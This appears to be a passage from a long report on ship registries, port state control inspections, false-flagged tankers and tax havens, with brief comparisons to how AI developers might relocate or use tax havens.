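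Panama's annual charge was less than 1 per cent of what the owner saved. Panama could hardly have charged owners most of that saving, because any other country could have offered the same freedom to hire. But owners did not choose on price alone. In the mid-1990s the Isle of Man, a British dependency, charged a single fee of £375 plus the cost of a survey, with no annual tax. One consultant found it the cheapest flag for large tankers, yet Panama and Liberia had far more tonnage. Carlisle attributes this to the Isle of Man's insistence on safe, well-maintained ships, since many owners would pay more for a less demanding register. Bankers' familiarity with the older flags may also have played a part.

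These sums describe an American owner. One whose own country already allowed cheap foreign crews had much less to gain.

### Why Washington tolerated it

American officials accepted the loss of ships from their own register partly because they expected to be able to use them in a war. During the Second World War the government had used charters and other arrangements to direct merchant ships of many flags. In the Cold War it made this practice a doctrine called effective US control. Officials counted American-owned ships under certain friendly flags, including those of Panama and Liberia, as available because the government could requisition or charter them in an emergency.

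Admiral Callaghan told the Senate committee in 1950 that the Navy had an understanding with Panama for the return of such ships. There was some precedent, since one large American company had made all its Panamanian ships available in the Second World War on the same terms as its American ones.

By 1959 the military had come to depend on the arrangement. *The Ability of the U.S. Merchant Marine to Respond*, a report by a National Academies panel, counted 518 American-owned ships under the flags of Panama, Liberia and Honduras. They made up 70 per cent of American tonnage in dry bulk carriers, which move cargoes such as ore and grain, and about half of the tonnage in tankers. They were also newer than the private American-flag fleet, which was almost twice as large but had the same number of postwar ships, 206.

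The National Academies panel did not think the government could move these ships to the American register. If owners had to give up the three flags, it expected them to choose European registers that Washington could not control. American unions were then boycotting the ships and trying to organise their crews, and the panel urged the government to tell the courts about its security interest. The unions lost in 1963, when the US Supreme Court held that American labour law did not cover foreign crews on foreign-flag ships, even if Americans ultimately owned the ships. The Court reasoned that the law of the flag state ordinarily governs a ship's internal affairs, much as the law of the chartering state governs a company's.

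The control was probably never as effective as its name suggested. The naval officer who defended the policy admitted that Panama might not be able to honour its promise in full. Later governments in Panama and Liberia were at times hostile to the United States, and Carlisle reports that the reliability of their flags came into serious question. The Marshall Islands register was partly a response to this, since its founders explicitly offered its ships for American military transport.

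The United States has kept the doctrine since the Cold War ended. In its *Request for Comments on the Renewal of a Previously Approved Information Collection* (2026), the Maritime Administration proposes to keep collecting data about ships under effective US control. According to an earlier notice from the agency, the Defense Department needs these ships to carry equipment and supplies.

### The fight over the "genuine link"

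European shipping countries had no such use for Panama and Liberia, which were taking business from them. Some tried to establish that a country could not give its nationality to a ship with which it had no real connection. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas lets each state set its own conditions for registration but requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. The state must also effectively control the ship in administrative, technical and social matters.

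The convention did not define the link or set a penalty for lacking it. An earlier draft had required the link for other countries to recognize a ship's nationality, but the conference removed those words. Without them, a country that thought a Liberian registration was a sham had no clear right to ignore it.

Liberia and Panama soon won another dispute about recognition. The UN's new shipping agency had to include the eight largest ship-owning nations on its safety committee. In 1959 its members left out Liberia and Panama, although both were among the top eight by registered tonnage, arguing that foreigners really owned the ships. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960, by nine votes to five, that the nations should be ranked by registered tonnage.

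The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea kept the phrase "genuine link" in Article 91 (quoted in full in Warioba (1999), *M/V "Saiga" (No. 2)*) and moved the flag state's duties to a separate article. A country that believes a flag state is neglecting its ships can report the facts. The flag state must then investigate, but it decides for itself whether it has met its duties.

A third convention, in 1986, tried to specify what the link required. A flag state would have had to reserve a share of either the ownership or the crewing of its ships for its own nationals, and to make sure that someone in the country could answer for each owner. The convention has never entered into force, because that required 40 countries with at least a quarter of the world's tonnage between them, and fewer than 20 have joined.

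The question came before a court in the 1990s because of the Saiga, a small tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. According to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *The M/V "Saiga" (No. 2) Case* (1999), a company in Cyprus owned the ship, a Scottish company managed it and a Swiss company had chartered it. The captain and crew were Ukrainian, and the ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, in the Caribbean.

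Guinea seized the *Saiga* in October 1997 and convicted the captain of breaking its customs laws. When Saint Vincent sued, Guinea replied that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality, because there was no genuine link between the ship and Saint Vincent. Quimbee's *The M/V "Saiga" (No. 2) (St. Vincent v. Guinea)* summarises this defence.

The tribunal rejected Guinea's argument. The judges held that the purpose of requiring a genuine link between a ship and its flag state is to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, not to give other states a test for challenging a registration. The tribunal ordered Guinea to pay Saint Vincent about $2.1 million in compensation.

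A ship with the right papers has the nationality written on them, even if its owner, manager and crew have never been to the country. This is stronger recognition than some European countries have traditionally given a Delaware charter. Governments that disliked a flag's standards therefore had to act against individual ships over their condition, which they could do when those ships came into port.

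### The unions' case and the owners' defence

The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which brings together seafarers' and dockworkers' unions, has campaigned against these flags since 1948. It mainly objects that international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions depend on flag states for enforcement, and many of those states have no inspectors and little interest in hiring them. ITF's *Flag State Performance* adds that the system puts "anonymity over accountability". A sailor owed wages may be dealing with a Liberian company whose only asset is the ship and whose real owner is unknown.

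Three oil spills from Liberian-flagged tankers, all far from Liberia, gave the critics public support. The Torrey Canyon ran aground off Britain in 1967, the Argo Merchant off Massachusetts in 1976 and the Amoco Cadiz off France in 1978.

The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) judges registers mainly by how crews are treated on their ships. If it declares a register a flag of convenience, its member unions may boycott that register's ships. It has spared some open registers with fair labour practices and condemned some European registers that let owners hire cheaply abroad.

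American shipowners preferred the phrase "flags of necessity". They argued that if they paid American wages, they would lose international cargoes to foreign competitors, and American sailors would not get the jobs anyway. The wage figures make this believable for bulk cargoes, which go to the cheapest carrier.

They also denied that their ships were unsafe. Panama required each ship to hold a certificate from one of three classification societies, private bodies that survey a ship's hull and machinery. Insurers would not cover an ocean-going ship without such a certificate. Private inspection can therefore do part of a flag state's work, although the owner pays the society and can look for a more lenient one. It does much less for crews, because an insurer has good reason to care whether a ship sinks but far less reason to care whether its crew is paid.

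European governments eventually copied part of what the open registries offered. By Carlisle's count, eleven countries gained second registers between 1984 and 1998, including the United States, whose second register was the Marshall Islands'. Norway's opened in 1987. These registers let owners keep a national or closely related flag while hiring more foreign sailors and paying less tax. At least for sailors' jobs and wages, this fairly clearly parallels the "race for the bottom" that William Cary saw in company charters.

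The second registers kept some ships but did not stop the departures. The share of German-owned ships under foreign flags rose from 66 per cent in 1997 to 85 per cent in 2007. Norway's share rose from 42 to 71 per cent, but Britain's fell from 75 to 64 per cent.

### Flags and owners in 2026

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, publishes the main figures on where ships are registered and who owns them. Its *Maritime and other transport* puts the world fleet on 1 January 2026 at 2.5 billion deadweight tons, a measure of the weight ships can carry. Liberia had 447 million of these tons, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, together about 45 per cent of the total. Singapore and Hong Kong, the next largest, bring the share to 58 per cent.

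The largest shipowners are elsewhere. Greek companies owned 397 million deadweight tons, Chinese companies 377 million and Japanese companies 243 million. These figures exclude ships under 1,000 gross tons, whose real owners are often unknown but which carry little of the world's cargo.

Shipowners still move between open registries. Liberia's registry has grown especially fast since 2018. Panama's has stayed roughly level over the past decade, but lost 3.9 per cent of its tonnage in the latest yearly comparison in ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* (2025).

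A country can have a large shipping business but few ships under its own flag. British companies owned, managed or operated 4 per cent of the world's trading fleet at the end of 2025, but only 0.4 per cent flew the British flag. Greece is the largest shipowning country, but ISL counted only 789 ships under its flag, compared with about 5,400 under Liberia's.

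## Port inspections, retaliation and false flags, 1978 to 2026

In March 1978 the steering gear of the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz failed off Brittany. The ship ran aground and broke into three parts, spilling more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission*, a German official account, also blames poor monitoring of the ship's condition, an inadequately trained crew and weak safety management on board. Liberia, as the flag state, was responsible for checking all three, but the oil came ashore in France.

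France could not close Liberia's register, and the law of the sea gave it no clear right to ignore a Liberian registration, but it could set conditions for ships that used its ports. Several western European maritime authorities had already agreed in The Hague to check living and working conditions on visiting ships, and the spill happened just before that agreement was due to take effect. Public anger then pushed governments towards a broader one. In January 1982 fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, the inspection of foreign ships by the country whose port they enter. It added safety and pollution to the checks. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Paris MoU, the organisation that runs the scheme, lists 28 member authorities, including Russia's, whose membership has been suspended since 2022. Malta, which has one of the largest open registries,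 is also a member.

### The "no more favourable treatment" rule

Under the Paris agreement, inspectors check each ship against the international conventions that the port state has joined, which cover matters such as fire safety, pollution, crew training and working conditions. The agreement added no safety standards of its own. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019), still gives the flag state the main responsibility for enforcing the conventions.

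A host that stays out of a convention to sell an exemption from it may only bring its clients longer inspections. Suppose an island state has not joined the convention on pollution from ships, and one of its tankers arrives in Rotterdam. Under the agreement, the Dutch inspector must give the tanker "no more favourable treatment" than a ship whose flag state has joined. Because the tanker has no certificate under the convention, the inspector examines it more closely, and the tanker must still offer a comparable level of protection.

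A port call gives a country legal authority over a foreign-flagged ship. The owner can change the ship's flag with paperwork but cannot change where the cargo has to go. AI laws that apply where a product is used rely on a similar constraint, because a developer can relocate without changing where its customers are.

Port inspections left most of the open registries' business intact. The conventions set minimum standards for ships and crews, but they do not require Liberia to tax shipowners or Greek owners to hire Greek sailors. A registry could therefore accept inspections in Europe and keep offering its clients low taxes and cheap crews, which had always been the main savings.

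### From risk score to refusal of entry

The Paris authorities cannot inspect every ship at every call, so they calculate a risk profile for each one and update it daily. According to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile*, a ship with five points is high risk. A tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship gets two points, and any ship more than 12 years old gets one. A flag with a poor inspection record adds one or two points, a poorly performing shipping company adds two, and a poor classification society adds one. Two or more detentions in the past three years add one point.

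A 15-year-old bulk carrier with a competent manager and no recent detentions gets three points for its type and age. If it flies the flag of the Comoros, which has one of the worst records, it gets two more and becomes a high-risk ship. Under Liberia's flag it stays at three, and it could qualify as low risk if its classification society, company and inspection record were all good enough.

According to the Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*, high-risk ships are due for inspection five to six months after their last one, standard-risk ships after 10 to 12 months, and low-risk ships after 24 to 36 months. A report from a harbour pilot, for example, may lead to an earlier inspection.

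The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency describes the stages of an inspection in *MGN 711 (M) The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026* (2026). The inspector first checks the ship's certificates and looks over the bridge, deck, engine room, galley and crew quarters. If there is evidence that the ship falls well short of a convention's requirements, the inspector carries out a more detailed inspection. High-risk ships, and tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships over 12 years old, get an expanded inspection at their periodic check and must stay in port until it is finished.

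If the inspector finds something clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the port state detains the ship. The owner must fix the fault before the ship sails, or take it to a repair yard on terms the authority sets. The owner also pays for the inspection. Appealing does not suspend the detention, and the owner must prove that it was unjustified.

Detention hurts one owner, while publication affects everyone who uses the same flag. The Paris MoU publishes the result for each ship and sorts flags into white, grey and black lists by their detentions over three years. It treats 7 per cent of inspections as the acceptable detention rate and allows a margin for chance. For a flag with N inspections, the limits are:

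- black list: more than 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N) detentions
- white list: fewer than 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N) detentions

Flags between the two limits go on the grey list. Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections between 2023 and 2025. Seven per cent of that is 401, and the margin is about 32, so Panama needed fewer than 369 detentions for the white list, and it had 338. Cameroon's ships had only 138 inspections, which put the black-list limit at 15 detentions, and they had 44.

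The last step is refusal of entry, usually called a ban. Under the 2019 text, a ship with a grey-list flag faces a ban after a third detention within two years, and one with a black-list flag after a third within three years. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second at least twelve. A third lasts at least two years and becomes permanent unless the ship meets several conditions, including flying a flag on neither the grey nor the black list. Changing the ship's flag or owner does not lift a ban, although an owner can escape other laws that depend on the flag by changing it.

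### Classification societies and insurers

Many flag states authorise classification societies to issue official safety certificates for their ships. The Paris MoU also ranks these societies, and a low rank adds to the risk score of every ship they certify, which makes lenient societies less attractive to owners. Between 2023 and 2025, inspectors held the Norwegian society DNV responsible for faults in 26 detentions out of 18,350 inspections, and the Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping for faults in 6 detentions out of 106 inspections. According to SWZ Maritime, societies and shipowners were very sceptical of port inspections at first.

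The agreement covers conventions on liability for oil pollution that require many ships to carry insurance, so an inspector can ask for proof of cover. Insurers can also use the inspection results. Steamship Mutual's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2025 Published* (2026), a notice from a ship insurer, gives the insurer's members the latest rankings of flags and societies. An owner who chooses a poorly ranked flag or society may therefore pay higher premiums even in a year when the ship isn't inspected.

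These consequences give a register a commercial reason to get rid of its worst ships. The Isle of Man once seemed to lose business by insisting on well-maintained ships. Now a register with a good record can offer its clients fewer inspections.

### How the open registries score

The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), a shipowners' trade association, publishes a yearly table of flag states' performance. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, Malta, the Marshall Islands and Panama) each have at most one negative indicator out of 19, as do China, Greece, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore.

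Shipowners chose the criteria, and they benefit if the flags they use look respectable. But the criteria draw on port inspection records and on which conventions a state has ratified, and outsiders can check both. The table is decent evidence that the big open registries have joined the main conventions and that their ships mostly pass inspection. It cannot prove that a flag state enforces the conventions it has joined. A count of negative indicators also does not show how far a flag is above or below each threshold. For example, the US Coast Guard still had the Bahamas on its list of flags to target when the table came out in January, and removed it later in the year, according to ICS (2026).

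Detention figures from the Paris MoU's annual report show more of the differences.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Bahamas | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% | White |
| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
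| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The Bahamas and Malta do about as well in port inspections as the United Kingdom. Panama's detention rate is more than twice theirs, although all of them are on the white list and pass the shipowners' test. Panama's rate is still far below that of the Comoros or Cameroon. A register's openness to foreign owners evidently does not determine how safe its ships are.

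Detention rates also depend on factors other than flag quality, including how inspectors choose ships, the type of ship and the inspecting country. Inspectors pick riskier ships more often. In 2025 the Paris authorities detained 6.8 per cent of the general cargo ships they inspected but only 2 per cent of container ships, so a register with many general cargo ships will look worse. The U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) gives a detention rate of 0.85 per cent, while figures in CNSS's *2025 China Port State Control Data Analysis Annual Report Officially Released* (2026) imply about 7 per cent in China. Differences in ship safety are unlikely to explain all of this eightfold gap.

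It is harder to establish whether inspections have made shipping safer. Deutsche Flagge credits them with reducing the number of ships with many faults. According to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, the Tokyo MOU, which coordinates inspections in the Asia-Pacific region, points to a falling casualty rate that correlates strongly with its detention rate. Newer ships and better navigation equipment could also have reduced accidents. Inspections probably helped, since they gave owners a reason to make repairs, but the correlation does not show how much.

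The detention rate in European port inspections rose from 2.94 per cent in 2020 to 4.18 per cent in 2025, when the Paris MoU recorded 688 detentions and 19 bans in 16,474 inspections. Its analysts found no single type of fault behind the increase. They also warn that some substandard ships now pass through European waters without entering a port, so port inspectors cannot check them.

Crews have also gained some protection. In a three-month campaign in 2024, inspectors checked wages and employment contracts on 3,863 ships and detained 30 for wage or contract problems. These inspections do not resolve the unions' complaint about low pay, because a ship can meet the convention's terms even if its crew earns very low wages.

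### China's inspections of Panama's ships

Port states can use their power to detain ships for safety defects to punish the ships' flag state. On 30 January 2026 Panama's Supreme Court ruled that a concession to run two ports, one at each end of the Panama Canal, was unconstitutional. A subsidiary of the Hong Kong company CK Hutchison held the concession. Panama took over the ports on 23 February and brought in companies from the Danish Maersk group and the Swiss-based shipping company MSC as interim operators, according to The Tico Times' *U.S. Monitors Surge in Detentions of Panama-Flagged Ships in Chinese Ports* (2026). The Chinese government's office for Hong Kong and Macau warned of "heavy prices".

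AP reported that Chinese ports detained 71 ships in January, 23 of them Panamanian, and 45 in February, 19 of them Panamanian. In March they detained about 70 Panamanian ships, three quarters of the total, according to US figures in The Maritime Executive's *Six States Criticize China for Detaining Panama-Flagged Ships*. By these figures, detentions of all other ships fell from 48 in January to a little over 20 in March. A general safety campaign would hardly have increased Panamanian detentions while detentions of other ships fell.

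The fullest account is in the 18 November annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. The Maritime Executive's *US Committee Urges Sanctions Over China’s Detention of Panama-Flagged Ships* (2026) summarises the findings. China's inspections of Panamanian ships rose from about 21 a month to 140 in May and affected around 500 ships in all. More than 80 ships left Panama's register in April and another 150 in May. China quietly ended the inspection effort in July after talks with Panama.

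The commission's monthly inspection figures may actually count detentions. China carried out 9,892 initial inspections in 2025, more than 800 a month, and it is hard to believe that only 21 a month were of Panamanian ships. Twenty-one is also exactly the average number of Panamanian ships detained per month in January and February. If the figures do count detentions, owners were under more pressure than inspections alone would have caused, because a detained ship cannot sail.

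China denied that this was retaliation. In July its foreign ministry said that Panamanian ships made up less than 20 per cent of foreign ships calling at Chinese ports in 2026 but caused around half of the accidents, deaths and missing persons (The Maritime Executive's *China Again Refutes US Claims of Maritime Coercion Against Panama*). It cited collisions with fishing boats and said the inspections were lawful. In June Panama's president, José Raúl Mulino, had told the Organization of American States that there was "no technical or safety justification" for the increase in detentions.

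The timing alone makes retaliation a much more likely explanation than China's. The number of detentions more than tripled just after Panama took over the ports, and the effort ended after talks between governments. Panamanian ships' poor record explains neither, and it would have justified more detentions in 2025 as well. China's argument does have some support, since Panamanian ships already made up almost a third of Chinese detentions in January, before the ruling could have had much effect, and they do fairly badly in Europe too. The commission is also not a neutral judge, because Washington wants to reduce Chinese influence in Panama.

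gCaptain's *US-Led Bloc Condemns China Pressure on Panama-Flagged Ships* reports that the United States and other governments issued a joint statement calling China's actions an attempt to politicise maritime trade. Owners still left Panama's registry. They could change flags cheaply, which had helped Panama attract them. Because the ships moved to other open registries, the Bahamas and the Marshall Islands, Panama lost clients but the ships did not return to the flags of their owners' countries. A large trading power can apparently damage one host quite quickly, but to end the trade in flags it would have to put similar pressure on every other host that might take the ships.

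### Ships with false flags

Panama's flag remained valid throughout the dispute, but some ships fly a flag that no government has granted them. The Democratic Republic of the Congo first raised the problem in 2017 at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, after finding about 73 ships using its flag fraudulently. On 25 November 2026 the agency put the number of falsely flagged ships worldwide at 587, up from 529 in April, according to *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026). Nearly 40 countries have reported misuse of their flags.

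Fraudsters set up websites that look like a government's ship register and sell forged certificates. Some of the countries they name have no international register. Infomarine's *Flag states rush to flush out fake registries* mentions false registers in the names of Botswana, Mali and Zimbabwe, all landlocked. Many of the buyers run tankers in the "shadow fleet", which carries oil in breach of Western sanctions. Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* (2026) cites the maritime data firm Windward, which counted 290 tankers with fraudulent flags in early 2026, 88 per cent of them linked to sanctions.

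Ships without a genuine flag often lack other safeguards too. Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting* reports that 356 of the 529 ships on the earlier list had no classification society. Insurers normally want to see a society's certificate, so many of these ships probably have no reliable cover for a spill. In April the IMO adopted non-binding guidelines on checking ships and owners before registration. Forgers have no reason to follow them, but the guidelines may help real registers spot a ship with a false history.

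The tribunal in the Saiga case protected a ship that had no real connection to its flag state, because that state had actually registered it. A forged certificate gives no such protection, and a warship may board a ship on the high seas on reasonable suspicion that it is stateless. On 1 December an EU naval force used this power in the Arabian Sea to board the Soufia 1, a tanker under EU sanctions. The force examined the tanker's papers and confirmed that it was stateless.

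European countries had already stepped up boardings closer to home. The Maritime Executive's *CREA* summarises a report by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a think tank that tracks Russian fuel exports. According to the report, authorities boarded and detained 13 tankers in European or British coastal waters in the first half of 2026. The number of false-flagged ships in Russia's shadow fleet fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June. The IMO's total rose over much of the same period, but it covers all false-flagged ships, not only those carrying Russian fuel.

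Many owners responded by getting a genuine flag from a government willing to register their ships. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 shadow-fleet ships joined Russia's register, and 93 of them were already under sanctions. One was the tanker Boracay, which France had intercepted off Saint-Nazaire in September 2025. The tanker was out of service for two months, and a court sentenced its captain in absentia to a year in prison. In January 2026 the ship reappeared as the Phoenix under the Russian flag, so a navy can no longer board it on the ground that it is stateless.

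## Tax havens and the campaign against them, 1920s to 2026

Port inspectors can examine a ship whatever flag it flies, but savings and company profits exist only as entries in accounts. For most of the twentieth century, a tax office had little power to see accounts in another country. *The Market for Tax Havens* (Laffitte, 2024) counts almost 50 tax havens today and none in the nineteenth century.

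### From Swiss banks to Irish subsidiaries

European governments raised income taxes steeply during and after the First World War, and wealthy people in countries bordering Switzerland moved shares and bonds to banks there. In 1932 French police searched the Paris offices of a Basel bank and found records of more than a thousand French clients. Two years later Switzerland passed a law that made it a crime for bank staff to reveal a client's affairs, protecting a business that had already grown large in the 1920s.

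In the late 1950s, London banks began to take deposits and make loans in US dollars on a large scale, in what became known as the eurodollar market. American law capped the interest that banks could pay on many deposits in the United States, but the cap did not apply in London. The Bank of England also largely did not regulate foreigners' business in foreign currencies. American banks that wanted a share of the market without paying for a London office opened branches in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands. Many of these branches were little more than a nameplate and a set of books that staff kept in New York.

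The Cayman Islands, a British territory with no income tax, passed laws for banks and trusts in the 1960s. In 1976 it added criminal penalties for breaching confidentiality. Registering a trust there costs $500, plus $500 a year, according to Laffitte. These fees are tiny for clients, but the offshore sector provided 33 per cent of the territory's tax revenue in 2020.

By Dharmapala's count, about three fifths of tax havens are former British colonies, compared with about a quarter of other countries. Historians disagree about how far Britain planned this. Vanessa Ogle argues that British officials condoned and sometimes encouraged havens as a way for poor territories to attract money. Sævold, who worked in the archives of the Bank of England and other British institutions, found that Britain improvised responses to each territory's problems and had no consistent policy. If Sævold is right,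 a haven can develop under a powerful state's protection without that state deciding to create one.

Ireland combined low tax with real industry. In 1956 it began exempting export profits from tax. It later taxed manufacturers' profits at 10 per cent, and since 2003 it has taxed most trading profits at 12.5 per cent. Ireland joined the European Community in 1973, which gave its factories access to a much larger market, so foreign firms built plants there as well as booking profits.

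Some firms paid far less than the official rate. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion from Apple, and calculated that one Irish subsidiary had paid 0.005 per cent tax on its European profits in 2014. The Irish government fought the order alongside Apple and lost in 2024. It probably fought because other foreign firms would have trusted its promises less if it had simply taken the money.

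### Hidden wealth and shifted profit

A saver in Lyon who opens an account in Geneva is still a French resident, and her residence makes her liable for French tax. She escapes that tax only if the authorities never learn about the account. This is tax evasion, which is illegal, and the haven earns its fees by keeping her account secret.

A multinational company has much less use for secrecy. It usually discloses its subsidiaries and moves profit by lawful, or at least arguable, means, so the haven's law actually governs the income. France can tax the interest on a resident's Geneva account as soon as it finds out about the account, but it may have no right to tax a company's Bermuda subsidiary even if it knows all about it.

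Companies appear to use tax havens more than individuals do, at least in the figures available to tax offices. Dharmapala and Hines cite about $7.4 billion of income that American individuals and trusts earned in a group of major havens in 2001 and 2002, excluding any income they hid. American companies' subsidiaries in the same havens earned $57.3 billion after tax in 2002.

Profit shifting means arranging payments within a corporate group so that its profit appears where tax is low. A subsidiary in a haven can lend money to a sister company in Germany, which deducts the interest from its German profit. The German company can also sell goods cheaply to the haven subsidiary, which resells them at full price. Rich countries require companies in the same group to charge each other what unrelated firms would pay, but this price is hard to establish for a unique patent because there are no comparable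 sales.

Companies can exploit this difficulty through royalties. Suppose a software company earns $100 million a year in a country with a 25 per cent tax rate. It sells the copyright in its program to a subsidiary in a haven, ideally before anyone can tell how valuable the program will be. It then pays the subsidiary $80 million a year to use the program. The haven taxes that income at 2 per cent.

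| Arrangement | Tax at home (25%) | Tax on haven profit | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No royalty | $25 million on $100 million | None | $25 million |
| $80 million royalty, 2% haven tax | $5 million on $20 million | $1.6 million | $6.6 million |
| The same royalty, 15% minimum tax | $5 million on $20 million | $12 million | $17 million |

The royalty saves the company $18.4 million a year. It would still save $8 million under a 15 per cent minimum tax, ignoring exemptions. The programmers, offices and customers stay where they were. An AI developer could do the same with the rights to a model, so it can use a tax haven without needing an AI haven.

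### Why small hosts can undercut large ones

A country that cuts its tax rate loses revenue from the businesses it already taxes. If an island's own businesses earn $10 million a year, cutting their rate from 25 to 2 per cent loses it $2.3 million a year. It gains 2 cents on each dollar of foreign profit, so it needs to attract $115 million of foreign profit a year to break even. Two companies like the one in the table would more than cover the loss.

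A country with domestic profits of $10 billion would lose $2.3 billion from the same cut. To recover that revenue, it would need to attract $115 billion of foreign profit, or more than 1,400 such companies. The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that multinationals shifted about $1 trillion to tax havens in 2022. The larger country would need more than a tenth of that to break even, while the island would need about a hundredth of one per cent.

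A large country could try to keep its existing revenue by offering a low rate only to foreigners, a practice called ring-fencing. It could also offer a low rate on one kind of income, as many countries now do for income from patents. Dharmapala suggests that such schemes amount to havens inside a country's own tax law.

Economists have a further reason to expect low rates in small countries. Investors can earn roughly the same return elsewhere, and a small country cannot change that return. If it taxes them, they invest less there until their after-tax return matches what they could get abroad, and local people bear the cost through lower wages and land prices. The government would do better to tax local people directly. This argument does not hold where investors need something only that country has. For example, a government can tax the owner of a rich copper mine heavily because the owner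 cannot dig the same copper elsewhere.

Some very small places may have become tax havens almost by accident. One purpose of a tax on company profits is to stop people from sheltering personal income inside a company. A government that has no personal income tax, perhaps because running one would cost too much, has less need for a company tax. Dharmapala reports that of 19 countries and territories without a corporate income tax between 2004 and 2013, 13 had no personal income tax either. A zero rate cost them nothing, and foreign companies could use it whether or not the government had foreigners in mind.

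### Does a tax haven need good government?

Most small countries are not tax havens, though by this reasoning almost all of them should be. Dharmapala and Hines explain this by the quality of government, using data for 209 countries and territories, including 33 havens. Their list of havens came from a 1994 economics paper that drew on US tax authorities' records. They measured the quality of government by averaging five World Bank scores, for political stability, effectiveness, the rule of law, control of corruption, and citizens' voice. They left out a sixth score, for regulation, because some of the surveys behind it include questions about taxes.

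The scores have a world average of zero, and about two thirds of countries fall between −1 and 1. Havens averaged 0.73 and other countries −0.13. Havens are also richer, smaller and closer to major financial centres, so the economists used a probit regression, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They held constant income per person, population, UN membership, access to the sea, distance from New York, Rotterdam or Tokyo, and region. They estimated that raising a small country's governance score from 0 (Brazil's) to 1 (Portugal's) increases its chance of being a haven from 24 to 63 per cent.

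They also compared havens with only the 76 other countries that resembled them most. The gap in government quality shrank to about 0.3 and was only borderline statistically significant. Separate data on American investment in 60 countries in 1999 suggest that good government might matter because investors respond to a low tax rate only when they expect it to last. In the better-governed half of these countries, a tax rate one percentage point lower went with about 7 per cent more investment. In the other half, the effect was under 2 per cent and could easily have been chance.

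Liberia fits this pattern badly. It was a tax haven through years of civil war, and the economists left it out of their regressions as an extreme case. They also found that countries with flags of convenience scored 0.38 on average, well below tax havens. Private managers abroad can run a ship register, but money in a local bank or subsidiary depends more directly on local courts and law.

Flystveit and Øyna dispute the finding in their Norwegian master's thesis, *The obscure truth about governance quality and tax havens* (2020). They reproduced the original result almost exactly with data for 2004. With data for 2019, the effect was no longer significant in a simple linear regression, but it was still significant in a probit regression. The difference between the two years' estimates could also be due to chance, so this evidence weakens the original result only a little.

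Their second test replaced the list of havens with the Financial Secrecy Index, a ranking by the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group. The index combines the secrecy of a country's laws with its share of the world's financial services for foreigners, which moves the United States from 73rd place on secrecy alone to second overall. The students found no significant link between this index and good government. But an index that gives so much weight to size is a poor test of which small countries become havens. The students' more persuasive objection is that foreign clients care about how a host treats foreign money, and a host may treat that money much better than it treats its own citizens.

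### How havens copy each other

Laffitte offers another explanation, that places become havens because demand for their services grows. He used academic papers, tax lawyers' guidebooks and advertising brochures to find out when 48 havens passed laws on matters such as bank secrecy and trusts. To see where clients come from, he used leaked records of more than 800,000 offshore companies and trusts. Although the business involves little more than paperwork, doubling the distance between a client's country and a haven roughly halves the use that clients make of it.

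This let Laffitte estimate demand for each possible haven from tax levels in nearby countries. When demand rose by one standard deviation, the probability that a very small country would become a haven rose by 97 per cent. The effect was weaker for larger countries and disappeared for those a quarter of the way up the size ranking. Laffitte's explanation is that offshore business draws workers and money away from other industries, so an island with few other industries has little to lose.

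Existing havens kept changing their laws because of competition, not rising demand. As British colonies became independent, many passed haven laws, and older havens updated theirs in response. Competition might have discouraged new laws by reducing what each haven could earn, but each new law also gave other havens a tested example. In the 1980s, several Pacific havens copied foreign laws word for word. A country that outlaws one offshore device may therefore soon face a new one in several havens at once.

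Laffitte estimates that becoming a haven raised growth in income per person by 3.4 percentage points a year over ten years. Other research has found no direct link between financial business in havens and local activity, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Total tax revenue in countries near havens did not fall noticeably, but their governments taxed work more and capital less. Much of the cost seems to have fallen on people who could not move their income abroad.

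### The blacklist of 2000

The OECD began its campaign in 1998 with a report on harmful tax competition, which Switzerland and Luxembourg, both members with strict bank secrecy, declined to support. In June 2000 it named 35 places as tax havens and threatened penalties for those that would not promise reform. It objected to their low rates, their ring-fencing and their refusal to share information with foreign tax offices. It also found 47 harmful schemes among its own members, so the havens could fairly complain of double standards.

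The United States then withdrew its support for much of the project. In 2001 the new Bush administration said it would not help dictate other countries' tax systems, and the OECD narrowed its demands mainly to sharing information. By 2004, according to Dharmapala and Hines, 33 jurisdictions had promised to cooperate, often on condition that OECD members did the same. Only Andorra, Liberia, Liechtenstein, the Marshall Islands and Monaco had not.

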